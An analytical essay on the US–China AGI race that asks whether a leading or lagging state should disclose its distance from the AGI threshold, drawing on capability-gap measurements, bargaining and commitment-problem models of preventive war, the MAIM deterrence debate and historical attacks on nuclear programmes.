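# Who Should Disclose First: Leading and Lagging States and Their Distance from AGI

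## What there is to disclose, and what rivals can already see

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most important cognitive work as well as people. The United States and China are the two states closest to building it, and each can see only part of the other's progress. Suppose that American companies are three months from AGI and Chinese companies are nine. If Washington told Beijing this, it might reassure Beijing, if Beijing had feared worse, or convince it that it has three months left to stop the American programme. Beijing could instead speak first and admit that it is nine months away. That would show that it poses no immediate danger, but it would also make Beijing the weaker party in every later negotiation. The two governments talked about AI in 2026, so this is a practical choice, and it depends on what there is to disclose and how much of it the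 other side already knows.

The *AGI threshold* is the point at which a state's AI can do most important cognitive work as well as people, and so might shift the balance of power. A state's *distance* is the number of months its programme still needs to reach that threshold. The programme includes private companies, because they build the strongest models in both countries. The state with the shorter distance is the *leader*, and the other is the *laggard*. The *lead* is the difference between their distances, so in the example the United States leads by six months. A *preventive attack* is a state's use of force, sabotage or a cyberattack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

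This use of "AGI" is close to the common one. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) note in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* that most definitions describe a system that performs valuable tasks at or above the human level, across a general range of work and with some autonomy. People still disagree about where the threshold lies. The argument here assumes a single fixed threshold that both states would recognise.

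### Distance and lead

In a second pair of states, the leader is 36 months from the threshold and the laggard 42. The lead is again six months, but the laggard has much longer to respond. At 3 against 9, it has three months to act before its rival has AGI, followed by six months in which only the rival has it. At 36 against 42, neither state has AGI for three years. In that time, a new training method, a stolen model or a cut in the supply of chips could erase the lead, and the governments would have time to negotiate. Forecasts are also less accurate at that range. If each estimate could be off by a year in either direction, neither state can be sure which is ahead, whereas at 3 against 9 an error of a month or two would not change the order.

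The size of the lead also matters in its own right. If the leader is again three months from AGI and the laggard is four, the leader would have AGI to itself for about a month. That may be too short to do much with it, so the laggard would have less to fear from waiting.

A single statement can reveal both a state's distance from AGI and its lead. If Beijing knows that it is nine months from AGI and Washington says that it is three months away, Beijing can work out that it is six months behind. If Beijing has no clear idea of its own distance, it learns only that the Americans are close. A statement about the lead alone, such as "we are six months ahead", would be true whether the two states were 3 and 9 months away or 36 and 42. What a disclosure reveals therefore depends on what the listener has already worked out, and outsiders have already worked out a good deal about the lead.

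### The gap between public models

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government makes its own measurements through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In April 2026 the centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had examined up to then, and CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the American frontier. The method comes from the study of school and aptitude tests, with AI models as the students and individual tasks as the exam questions. Model *i* has a capability θᵢ and task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The model solves the task with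 probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)),

so a model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted these capabilities and difficulties to results from 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and 35 models. It then plotted capability against release date and drew a trend line through each country's best models. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines, that is, how long ago American models stood where Chinese models stand now.

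OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a given task, so the American model's odds were more than twelve times as high.

DeepSeek's own figures gave a much smaller gap. On the tests it chose to report, its model was about level with American models that were two months old. The choice of tests explains most of the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, the scores were 44% and 78%. Public questions can leak into a model's training data, or a developer can tune a model to them. CAISI has a stake in the result, since NIST calls it a key element in its efforts to secure American leadership in AI. But CAISI committed to its tests before it had the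 results, and Epoch AI, which is outside government, estimates a gap similar to CAISI's.

The lag also depends on which skill is measured. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, was similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December, a lag of about six months. In cyber capability it was similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of about four months. A government that worries mainly about cyberattack would therefore see a shorter gap in the same report than one that worries about AI research.

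In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and for a few weeks estimates of the gap diverged. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the release upset American officials and executives who had taken comfort in a gap of six to 12 months. Nathan Lambert, in the newsletter Interconnects, thought the gap had shrunk from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, put it at a couple of weeks, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

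Government testers then found a wide gap in one skill, hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, against 28.5 for the best American models. When asked to build attacks from 41 known flaws in browser software, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. The testers used only a few benchmarks and called the result preliminary, but the browser results are hard to reconcile with a gap of a couple of weeks.

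By the end of the year the gap had widened again. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. On 8 December the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, had 47 points, 18 fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the difference had been four. The gap grew partly because the index now gives more weight to private questions and to long, complex tasks where Chinese models do worse. But the top American score also rose by seven points in little more than a month, while the top Chinese score rose by one. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November of a gap of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

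Some widely quoted figures look far smaller. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a difference of 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3%, "the lowest on record". These are differences in score, and a small difference in score can correspond to a long lag in time. When every good model scores near the maximum on a test, they all land within a few points of each other. In CAISI's own results, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on a mathematics competition, which doesn't show that the two are equally capable.

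Converting points to months also requires knowing how fast the frontier is moving. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared models that anyone can download with those that companies keep on their own servers, regardless of country, and found a gap of eight points on Epoch's index, or four months. Epoch AI also finds that the best score has climbed about 90% faster since April 2024, so at the earlier pace the same gap would have been nearly eight months.

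Six to nine months is a fair reading of all this for late 2026. It is a reading of the past, however, and the lead concerns the future. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, separates the backward-looking gap, which is what evaluators measure, from the forward-looking gap, the time the laggard will need to catch up. The two are equal only if both sides advance at the same pace. Let the leader's distance be *d* months, the backward-looking gap *g* months, and the laggard's pace a fraction *s* of the leader's. Then

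lead = (d + g) / s − d.

If *g* is seven months and both states move at the same pace, the lead is seven months however far the leader is from the threshold. If the laggard moves at two thirds of the leader's pace, the lead is 12 months when the leader is three months from the threshold and more than 28 months when it is 36 months away. If the laggard is faster, the lead shrinks, and the laggard may reach the threshold first.

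It is unclear whether American or Chinese companies are improving faster. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power ("compute") as two leading Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined, and labs need compute to run experiments. But a follower can copy published methods and learn from a stronger model's output. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) argues that China's strength lies in having dozens of capable companies, compared with three American ones at the frontier. The recent scores suggest that the Americans are improving faster, but they cover only about a month.

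### What stays out of sight

All of these estimates are based on publicly available models, but companies also have unreleased ones. The forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* puts the gap at under two months. One commenter objected that Anthropic was already running its Mythos model internally in February 2026, while Moonshot had probably released its latest model within a couple of weeks of finishing it. Counting from the best internal models, the commenter estimated the gap at about six months. The numbers are a forum user's guesses, but the reasoning is sound. An estimate of the full gap should add to the public gap any extra time that American companies hold their models back compared with Chinese companies.

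CAISI's tests of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations, helped show how far a company's best model can be ahead of its public one. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks, CAISI measured 57% for Mythos Preview and 38% for Opus 4.8, Anthropic's public flagship until June. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Judging Anthropic by Opus 4.8 would therefore have missed more than half of its lead over GLM-5.2 on this test.

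The longer developers can hide their progress, the more each can gain by secretly speeding up, and the harder it is to keep them all to a slower, safer pace. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two developers who each choose a speed between zero and one, and whose progress becomes visible only after a fixed lag. If both have been holding to speed *g* for safety's sake and one secretly goes to full speed, it gains (1 − *g*) times the lag before its rival can notice. With *g* at one half and a lag of six months, that gain equals three months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the model for companies but think it may also apply to the United States and China.

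Distance from AGI is harder to observe than the lead, because no AGI exists yet to compare current models with. The best-known measure is the time horizon, from the evaluation group METR. It is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

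Extending that line gives an estimate of the distance to the threshold, but the estimate depends heavily on how the threshold is defined. If it means tasks that take a working month, about 167 hours, the distance is nine or ten months. If it means tasks that take a working year, the distance is about 22 months. Both targets are reasonable, and the choice between them changes the estimate by a year, which is more than the whole gap between the two countries. At the same doubling time, the models of a laggard seven months behind would manage tasks about a quarter as long as the leader's.

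The line may also be measuring the easier part of the work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own researchers, who judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Important cognitive work requires a lot of such judgment, so a state's models could have a very long time horizon in software and still be some way from the threshold.

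More direct evidence comes from how much the companies already use AI for their own research. Huxiu reports that AI agents now work the equivalent of 5.7 working days each day for the average OpenAI researcher, up from half a day. The figure counts hours, so a rival cannot tell from it how much of that work succeeds. Still, it concerns how the next model is being built, and a rival could hardly have found it out on its own.

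Because data centres are large, a rival can count the chips in them, but the count has turned out to be a weak guide to how big a model a company has trained. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, states that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan credits most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, though he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

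A laggard with modest data centres could be nearer to the threshold than its chips suggest, if it has the algorithms. A leader with huge data centres has more in reserve than its models suggest, because it reached its present level without using all its computing power. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, a reader of Kaplan's article called it very bad news for international agreements that rely on watching large computing clusters. That may go too far, because the statement covers most of the year's Claude models, but the strongest may have used more. Still, a government that estimates a rival's distance from AGI using satellite photographs of data centres should trust its estimates less than it did.

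### Who knows a state's distance

In practice, a few companies hold the evidence of how far the United States is from the threshold. A state's distance is that of its fastest programme, so a government has to ask every serious developer and take the smallest answer. If one company keeps a breakthrough to itself, the government will overestimate its distance. The US government has three such companies to ask. If Gul is right about the depth of the Chinese field, the Chinese government has dozens, and the front runner among them keeps changing.

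Washington does have some access. CAISI is the industry's main government contact for testing, and it has run American models, including Mythos Preview, with some of their safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. Officials can learn a lot from such tests about what a finished model can do, but little about how fast the next one is coming. Washington also seems poorly informed about China. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) called the country's progress towards frontier models one of the biggest unknowns in AI security.

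Some companies have begun to publish more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* begins by admitting that the world cannot see inside AI companies. It proposes that they report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents doing it, and how they divide their compute. According to Huxiu, the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads has risen from under 1% to 26%. Anthropic also plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk staff. All of this is voluntary and comes from one company in one country.

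For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside evaluators saw internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company described its cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A government that wanted to prove to a rival how far it was from AGI would need to show much the same material, and its companies would have the same reason to object.

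Full access did not produce a firm answer either. METR reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to interpret much of what they saw. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the central estimate from people with that access, which is that capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Work that would have taken 18 months at the old pace would take nine months at double speed, but anywhere from six to 14 months across the interval. That eight-month spread is about as wide as the whole gap between American and Chinese public models.

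## Why a leader may fear showing its lead

A leader that shows its lead may convince its rival to attack before the lead turns into power. Suppose again that the United States is three months from the AGI threshold and China is nine. Beijing might prefer a conflict now, between rough equals, to whatever terms Washington could impose once it alone had AGI. American officials could promise restraint and mean it, but nothing would hold them or their successors to the promise. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a state cannot guarantee that it won't exploit the power it will have later.

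### The promise that nobody can enforce

War is wasteful, so two rational states should be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why they may fail. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it. Or they may understand each other perfectly but be unable to make each other keep a deal. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) finds that preventive wars come from this inability to commit, which becomes dangerous when shifts in power are large and rapid.

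Powell begins with a case in which the balance of power does not change. States A and B dispute a territory worth 1. A would win a war with probability *w*, and war would destroy a fraction *d* of the territory's value. A can therefore expect *w*(1 − *d*) from fighting, and it will accept any offer at least that good. If B offers exactly that much, it keeps 1 − *w*(1 − *d*). If B fights, it can expect only (1 − *w*)(1 − *d*), which is lower by *d*, the value the war would destroy, so B prefers to make the offer however strong A is.

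An example with invented numbers shows why B may attack if A is growing stronger. The two states have 100 units of value to divide, 20 before A reaches AGI and 80 afterwards. Today each would win a war half the time, but once A has AGI, B would win only one time in ten. War destroys a fifth of whatever is at stake. If B fights now, it expects half of the 80 units left after the war, or 40. If it waits, A can give it at most the 20 units available today. Once A has AGI, B could expect only a tenth of the 64 units left after a war, or 6.4, so A would have no need to offer more. Waiting brings B at most 26.4 units, so it attacks.

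An even split would have given each side 50 units, compared with 40 from war. Both would accept that split if they could rely on it, but B knows in advance that after reaching AGI, A could take 73.6 of the remaining 80 units. If B's chance of winning fell only from five in ten to four in ten, B could expect 25.6 units later and 45.6 in all, which is better than fighting. A deal is therefore possible when the shift in power is small, but not when it is large. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people, and calls the commitment problem the more dangerous of the two.

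### When a strike looks better than waiting

In that example B knew exactly what was coming. A real laggard has to guess how near its rival is. Let *p* be the probability, in the laggard's eyes, that the leader is near the AGI threshold. Let *s* be the chance that a strike works, *L* the laggard's loss if the rival gets there first, and *c* the cost of striking, including retaliation. A laggard that waits can expect to lose p × L. A laggard that strikes pays *c* and still loses *L* if the rival was near and the strike failed, so it can expect to lose p × (1 − s) × L + c. Striking looks better when

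p × s × L > c.

The *strike threshold* is the value of *p* at which the two sides are equal:

p* = c / (s × L).

With L = 100, s = 0.5 and c = 30, the threshold is 0.6. If the cost falls to 20, the threshold falls to 0.4. If Beijing thought the chance was 0.5 that the United States was near AGI, it would hold back at a cost of 30 and attack at a cost of 20, so a modest change in cost can decide the matter. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these quantities.

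Disclosure works mainly by changing *p*. Suppose Beijing puts *p* at 0.3 and Washington then proves that it is three months from AGI. *p* jumps to nearly one, far above either threshold. Now suppose Beijing puts *p* at 0.7 and Washington proves that it is 36 months away. *p* drops to almost zero, and Beijing has almost no reason left to attack. A leader that is close to AGI therefore has reason to fear showing its lead, but one that is years away may be safer if it discloses.

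The rule leaves out the option of waiting for better information. A laggard can spend a year finding out more and lose little if it believes its rival is three years from AGI, but not if it believes its rival is three months away.

The rule also applies to attacks short of open war. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that some attacks on an AI programme would cost the attacker very little, so even a small chance of success might tempt it. Suppose an attack has a one-in-five chance of working but costs only 5 because the attacker expects to escape blame. With the same *L* of 100, the threshold is 0.25. A state that would never start a war over AGI might try such an attack on much weaker evidence. Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less, which would lower *s* and raise the threshold.

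### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threshold is already low. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they predict that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence. They most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A state that lost control of the recursion would endanger every other country, and one that kept control could dominate them, so rivals would have a motive to sabotage the project either way.

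They also argue that sabotage is much easier than defence, so a state that bids for dominance must expect rivals to disable its project before it succeeds, which should deter it from trying. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and say the AI superpowers are already in it. In terms of the strike rule, they believe that *L* is enormous, *s* is high and *c* is bearable.

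If they are right, a leader near the threshold has good reason to fear revealing how close it is. But they also expect the threat of sabotage to produce more openness, because a rival could use that threat to demand inspections. Inspectors could tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves consumers, so the rival would have less reason to attack the data centre by mistake.

Critics doubt that rivals could observe each other's progress well enough for any of this to work. Jason Ross Arnold gives several reasons in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Governments watch chips and data centres, but a better algorithm can matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that had needed far less hardware. A breakthrough may also happen in any of many laboratories, and faster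 than intelligence agencies can report it. Spying to monitor a programme looks much like spying to steal from it, so monitoring can itself raise tension.

Arnold describes two errors Washington might make. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until too late. Governments fear missing a real threat more, so they may accept more false alarms. Outsiders have overestimated Anthropic's computing power, which supports his case.

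He also fears a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack if it believes its rival is close to AGI, and so decides to attack first. Let *f* be a state's chance of winning if it attacks first, and *g* its chance if it waits and the other side attacks. Fearon shows that no peaceful division is safe when f − g exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. If a state would win 70% of the time by going first and 30% by going second, and war costs each side 15% of the prize, the 40-point advantage exceeds the combined cost of 30 points. Each side would then be tempted to attack even if neither wanted a war.

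Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, make a different comparison with nuclear deterrence. Everyone can recognise a nuclear launch, but AI improves in small steps, and it is hard to say which step should provoke an attack. A threat of sabotage may also lack credibility, because the target can threaten to retaliate. They note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If China believed that, *c* would be very large even for an attack that killed nobody.

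Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that any race to superintelligence has these problems, with or without MAIM as a policy, because states would still be afraid and poorly informed. They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. They argue that an intelligence recursion is clear enough to serve as a red line, and that rivals would have time to respond because most projections put months or years between its start and superintelligence. Talks between governments could make the line more precise.

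Their reply defends the policy convincingly, but it does little to reassure a leader. They accept that poor visibility "plausibly would drive states toward early or miscalculated escalation". The red line they propose also makes some existing disclosures more dangerous. Anthropic already publishes the share of research led by its own models, which roughly measures how near the company is to a recursion. No government has said what share it would tolerate, so Anthropic cannot know how Beijing will read the next figure.

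### Would a nuclear power take the risk?

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which affects both sides of the strike rule. An attack on American AI programmes could escalate to nuclear war, which raises *c*. China would still have its weapons after the United States reached AGI, which may reduce *L*.

Fearon makes the argument about *L* in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, 30 years after his paper on war. To escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, a state with AGI would have to destroy almost all of its rival's weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defence against them. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse at full scale, and the rival could keep adding decoys and other countermeasures. North Korea's population is 7% of America's and its economy is tiny, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.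 The United States would have no easier time conquering China, even if AGI greatly enlarged the American economy.

If Fearon is right, *L* might be 40 instead of 100. With s = 0.5 and c = 30, the strike threshold p* would be 1.5. No probability can exceed one, so Beijing would not strike even if it were certain that the United States was about to reach AGI. But nuclear weapons make preventive attack unattractive only as long as the laggard trusts its own to survive. A government that expected AGI to cancel its nuclear deterrent would set *L* far higher. At L = 1,000, it would be willing to strike with c = 300 on the same evidence as with L = 100 and c = 30, because multiplying both L and c by ten leaves p* at 0.6.

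Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but he worries that states whose deterrents seemed less secure would rush to build new weapons, and that mutual fear in a crisis could tempt one of them to strike first.

Mueller argues in his chapter that a government acts on what it believes *L* to be, so a mistaken belief that AGI will bring total dominance can cause an attack just as a correct one can. He therefore advises a leading state not to exaggerate the military power of AGI to a rival that already feels insecure.

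Mueller also questions whether China would want to attack. It might choose to be a fast follower, letting the Americans reach AGI first, learning from their work and then putting the technology to better use. In that case *L* would be small, and an attack would damage the research China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI. The present gap between public models is small enough to make following a reasonable plan. Following would be a worse plan if the leader's AI began to speed up its own development, because the follower might then fall further behind each month.

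Zachary Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues at RAND, an American policy institute, share this scepticism in their 2025 article *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Burdette's work at the low end of the range of opinion on preventive conflict and Hendrycks's at the high end. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also draw on Burdette in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

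Yet Rendall and colleagues do not rule war out. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to avoid what it saw as an unacceptable shift in power. They think a state would be most likely to take such a risk if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. Much of the protection they describe comes from rivals' disbelief that the leader is close to AGI, and a leader would lose that protection by proving how close it was.

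A leader can also try to change the other terms. Mueller sorts the options into protecting the programme, threatening retaliation and reassuring the rival. Protection lowers *s*, but it is expensive, and an attacker needs only one weak point. Threats raise *c*, but only if the leader can tell who attacked it. Reassurance lowers *L*, but it conflicts with protection, since a state cannot both shield its programme completely and leave it exposed to show good faith. Details that prove how far a programme has got may also help a rival attack it, so a leader that discloses its distance would be wise to reveal as little as possible about how and where its companies do the work.

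### Who has attacked whom

The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, since the attackers wanted to stop a rival from acquiring a weapon that would change the balance of power. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. The United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites during the 1991 Gulf War. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States attacked Iran's programme. Each time, the attacker was stronger and the target had no nuclear weapons. Iran and Iraq, which were more evenly matched, also bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, but they were already at war.

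*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked nuclear programmes or seriously considered it. Fuhrmann and Kreps found attacks more likely when the two states had fought before, when their foreign policies diverged, and when the state seeking the weapon was highly autocratic. The United States and China fought each other in Korea and disagree about a great deal, but the finding about autocracy fits an American attack on China better than a Chinese attack on the United States.

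None of these cases resembles the attack that an American leader would fear, in which the state that is behind strikes a nuclear power that is ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran, but Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. A better comparison may be the early 1960s, when, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It held back even though it was far stronger than China, which had no bomb until 1964.

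Weaker states do sometimes start wars against stronger ones. Mueller cites Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and he thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might feel similarly desperate. China is also weaker only in a narrow sense, since a country can trail by six months in AI and still have a formidable military. The historical record is therefore some evidence against a Chinese attack, but it contains few cases, and none closely matches this one.

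Showing a lead gives the laggard a clearer warning. Stronger states have repeatedly attacked weaker ones to preserve an advantage, and Mueller notes that a state that already had AGI might attack to remain the only state with it. China has its own reasons to worry about the consequences of an American lead.

### Whether silence protects a leader

If proving that it is close to AGI would put a leader in danger, the obvious response is to keep quiet. A rival that cannot tell how close the leader is may not know when to strike. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the leader threatens massive retaliation, protects its programme and makes its progress hard to judge. They call this risky but not obviously worse than MAIM without agreed red lines.

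Silence leaves *p* unchanged, however, and it may already be too high. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) models states that can secretly invest in military power. If a rival can see a state's investment, the rival's threat of war deters it and peace holds. If the investment is hidden, the state is tempted to make it and present its new strength as an accomplished fact. The rival knows this and may attack without proof. Some of the states attacked this way will have no programme, as Iraq had none when the United States invaded in 2003.

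The paper's most surprising result is that a state not near AGI faces more danger when preventive war works better. Under the strike rule, with L = 100 and c = 30, raising *s* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the threshold from 0.6 to 0.375. The rival will now attack even if it thinks there is only a 40% chance that the other state is near AGI. If its estimates are accurate, six in ten attacks made at that estimate will hit a state that was not near AGI, which could be a leader with years still to go.

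That is a strong argument for openness, but it assumes that the rising state will choose not to invest. In the model, transparency brings peace because that state can see that investing would mean war. This assumption fits AI poorly because American companies build AI mainly for commercial reasons and would have to stop or slow down for the same bargain to work. If they carried on, transparency would only give Beijing a clearer view of the shift in power it feared.

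In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps reaches a similar conclusion about secrecy through a different argument. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states know too little about each other's abilities and intentions. She compares this period to the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks states should share enough evidence for rivals to follow their progress, such as test results and the scale of their computing, but not the models themselves. AGI might then make relations safer by helping governments foresee how the other side would react to a decision.

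Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. In that time, regular disclosure could correct many false alarms before either side had anything to attack. Her advice is harder to apply when the time horizons of public models are doubling every few months, because the alarm may be justified. Uncertainty is dangerous when it makes a rival look more threatening than it is, but if the rival really is three months from AGI, uncertainty may be why nobody has attacked it. Kreps accepts that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up while another stays closed, and she suggests small, verifiable steps.

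Another drawback of hiding strength is that rivals do not yield to strength they cannot see. Fearon gives the example of Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win a war, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan knew much more than Russia did about the quality of its own army, and most historians think it would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians would not have believed a mere announcement of Japan's strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. Japan kept its secrets, and the two countries went to war. A leader in AI that hides its progress may likewise face a rival that demands too much because it underestimates the leader.

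Even if Washington says nothing about how close it is to AGI, others will. Mueller points out that the government is a small voice on AGI compared with companies and individuals who have strong reasons to attract investment. If an American company tells its investors that AGI is close, Beijing hears it too. Washington might prefer that Beijing hear an accurate estimate of 18 months rather than a company's boast of six.

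### What full information would leave unsolved

If verification worked perfectly, each state would know to the day how far the other was from AGI. Misunderstandings like those of 1904 would disappear, but the commitment problem would remain. In the 100-unit example, neither state had any secrets, and B attacked because it understood its position exactly.

Powell argues that learning more about an opponent can make war more likely. In the 1930s, British leaders did not know how much Hitler wanted, and they made one concession after another, hoping to satisfy him. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they grew more confident that no concession they could accept would be enough. Shortly before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, confessed that he saw no way to accommodate him. Britain had learned that it faced an opponent it would rather fight. A laggard that had taken comfort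 in doubts about the leader's progress could likewise come to prefer fighting once it learned of the leader's lead.

A leader that wants to disclose its distance safely must therefore also change what the rival expects it to do with AGI. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could commit not to threaten the survival of other states, which they call trampling them, even if AI gave it the power to do so. They identify two obstacles. The *power shift problem* is that a government's conduct today is a poor guide to its conduct when it is much stronger, and a penalty that looks large now may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. The *type shift problem* is that intentions change, because elections bring in new leaders and the old ones may develop new ambitions once domination becomes possible. This second problem is worse at long distances, since officials who make a promise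 when AGI is 36 months away may have left office before it matters.

Because of these obstacles, most ordinary ways of showing good faith fail. A state might spend money on a gesture of peace, but an aggressive state would do the same. If dominating its rivals were worth 100 to it, it would willingly spend 20 to avoid being attacked before then. A public promise puts the leader's reputation at stake, but the damage from breaking it would also have to exceed 100 to deter an aggressive leader. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be strong enough to do so.

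Patell and Guest think a deposit is more promising, though they call it speculative. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But nobody knows how large the deposit would have to be, and a state powerful enough to overpower its rivals might be able to take it back. A more ambitious option would be to build AI systems that refuse to help with such an attack, whoever gives the order. Developers cannot yet make refusals that reliable, and a rival would also have to check that there were no other, secret systems.

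Other measures could begin sooner. Developers could write respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. The wording of that requirement would need to cover AI weapons. A 2014 war powers bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack with AI weapons might meet neither condition. Patell and Guest believe that no single measure would be enough but several together might be.

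Some of these measures would reveal a lead. If the Pentagon suddenly tightened its rules for secret weapons derived from AI, Beijing could infer that such weapons were on the way. Patell and Guest expect the benefit to outweigh this risk, because a change in the rules is only weak evidence of a decisive weapon. The evidence would be stronger if the change came soon after a breakthrough, so a leader would do better to adopt such rules early.

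Reassurance does not have to be complete. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt whether AI can give any state decisive power, whether the United States is about to get it, and whether it would use it to trample others. Proof of a short distance reduces the doubt about timing but leaves the others. Let *q* be the chance, as Beijing sees it, that the United States could and would use AGI against it. The rule becomes

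p × q × s × L > c.

If Washington has proved that it is three months from AGI, *p* is about one. With L = 100 and s = 0.5, Beijing attacks only if *q* is above 0.6 when c = 30, or above 0.4 when c = 20. To avoid an attack, Washington would only have to persuade Beijing that the probability of the worst outcome was below this threshold, not that Washington was harmless.

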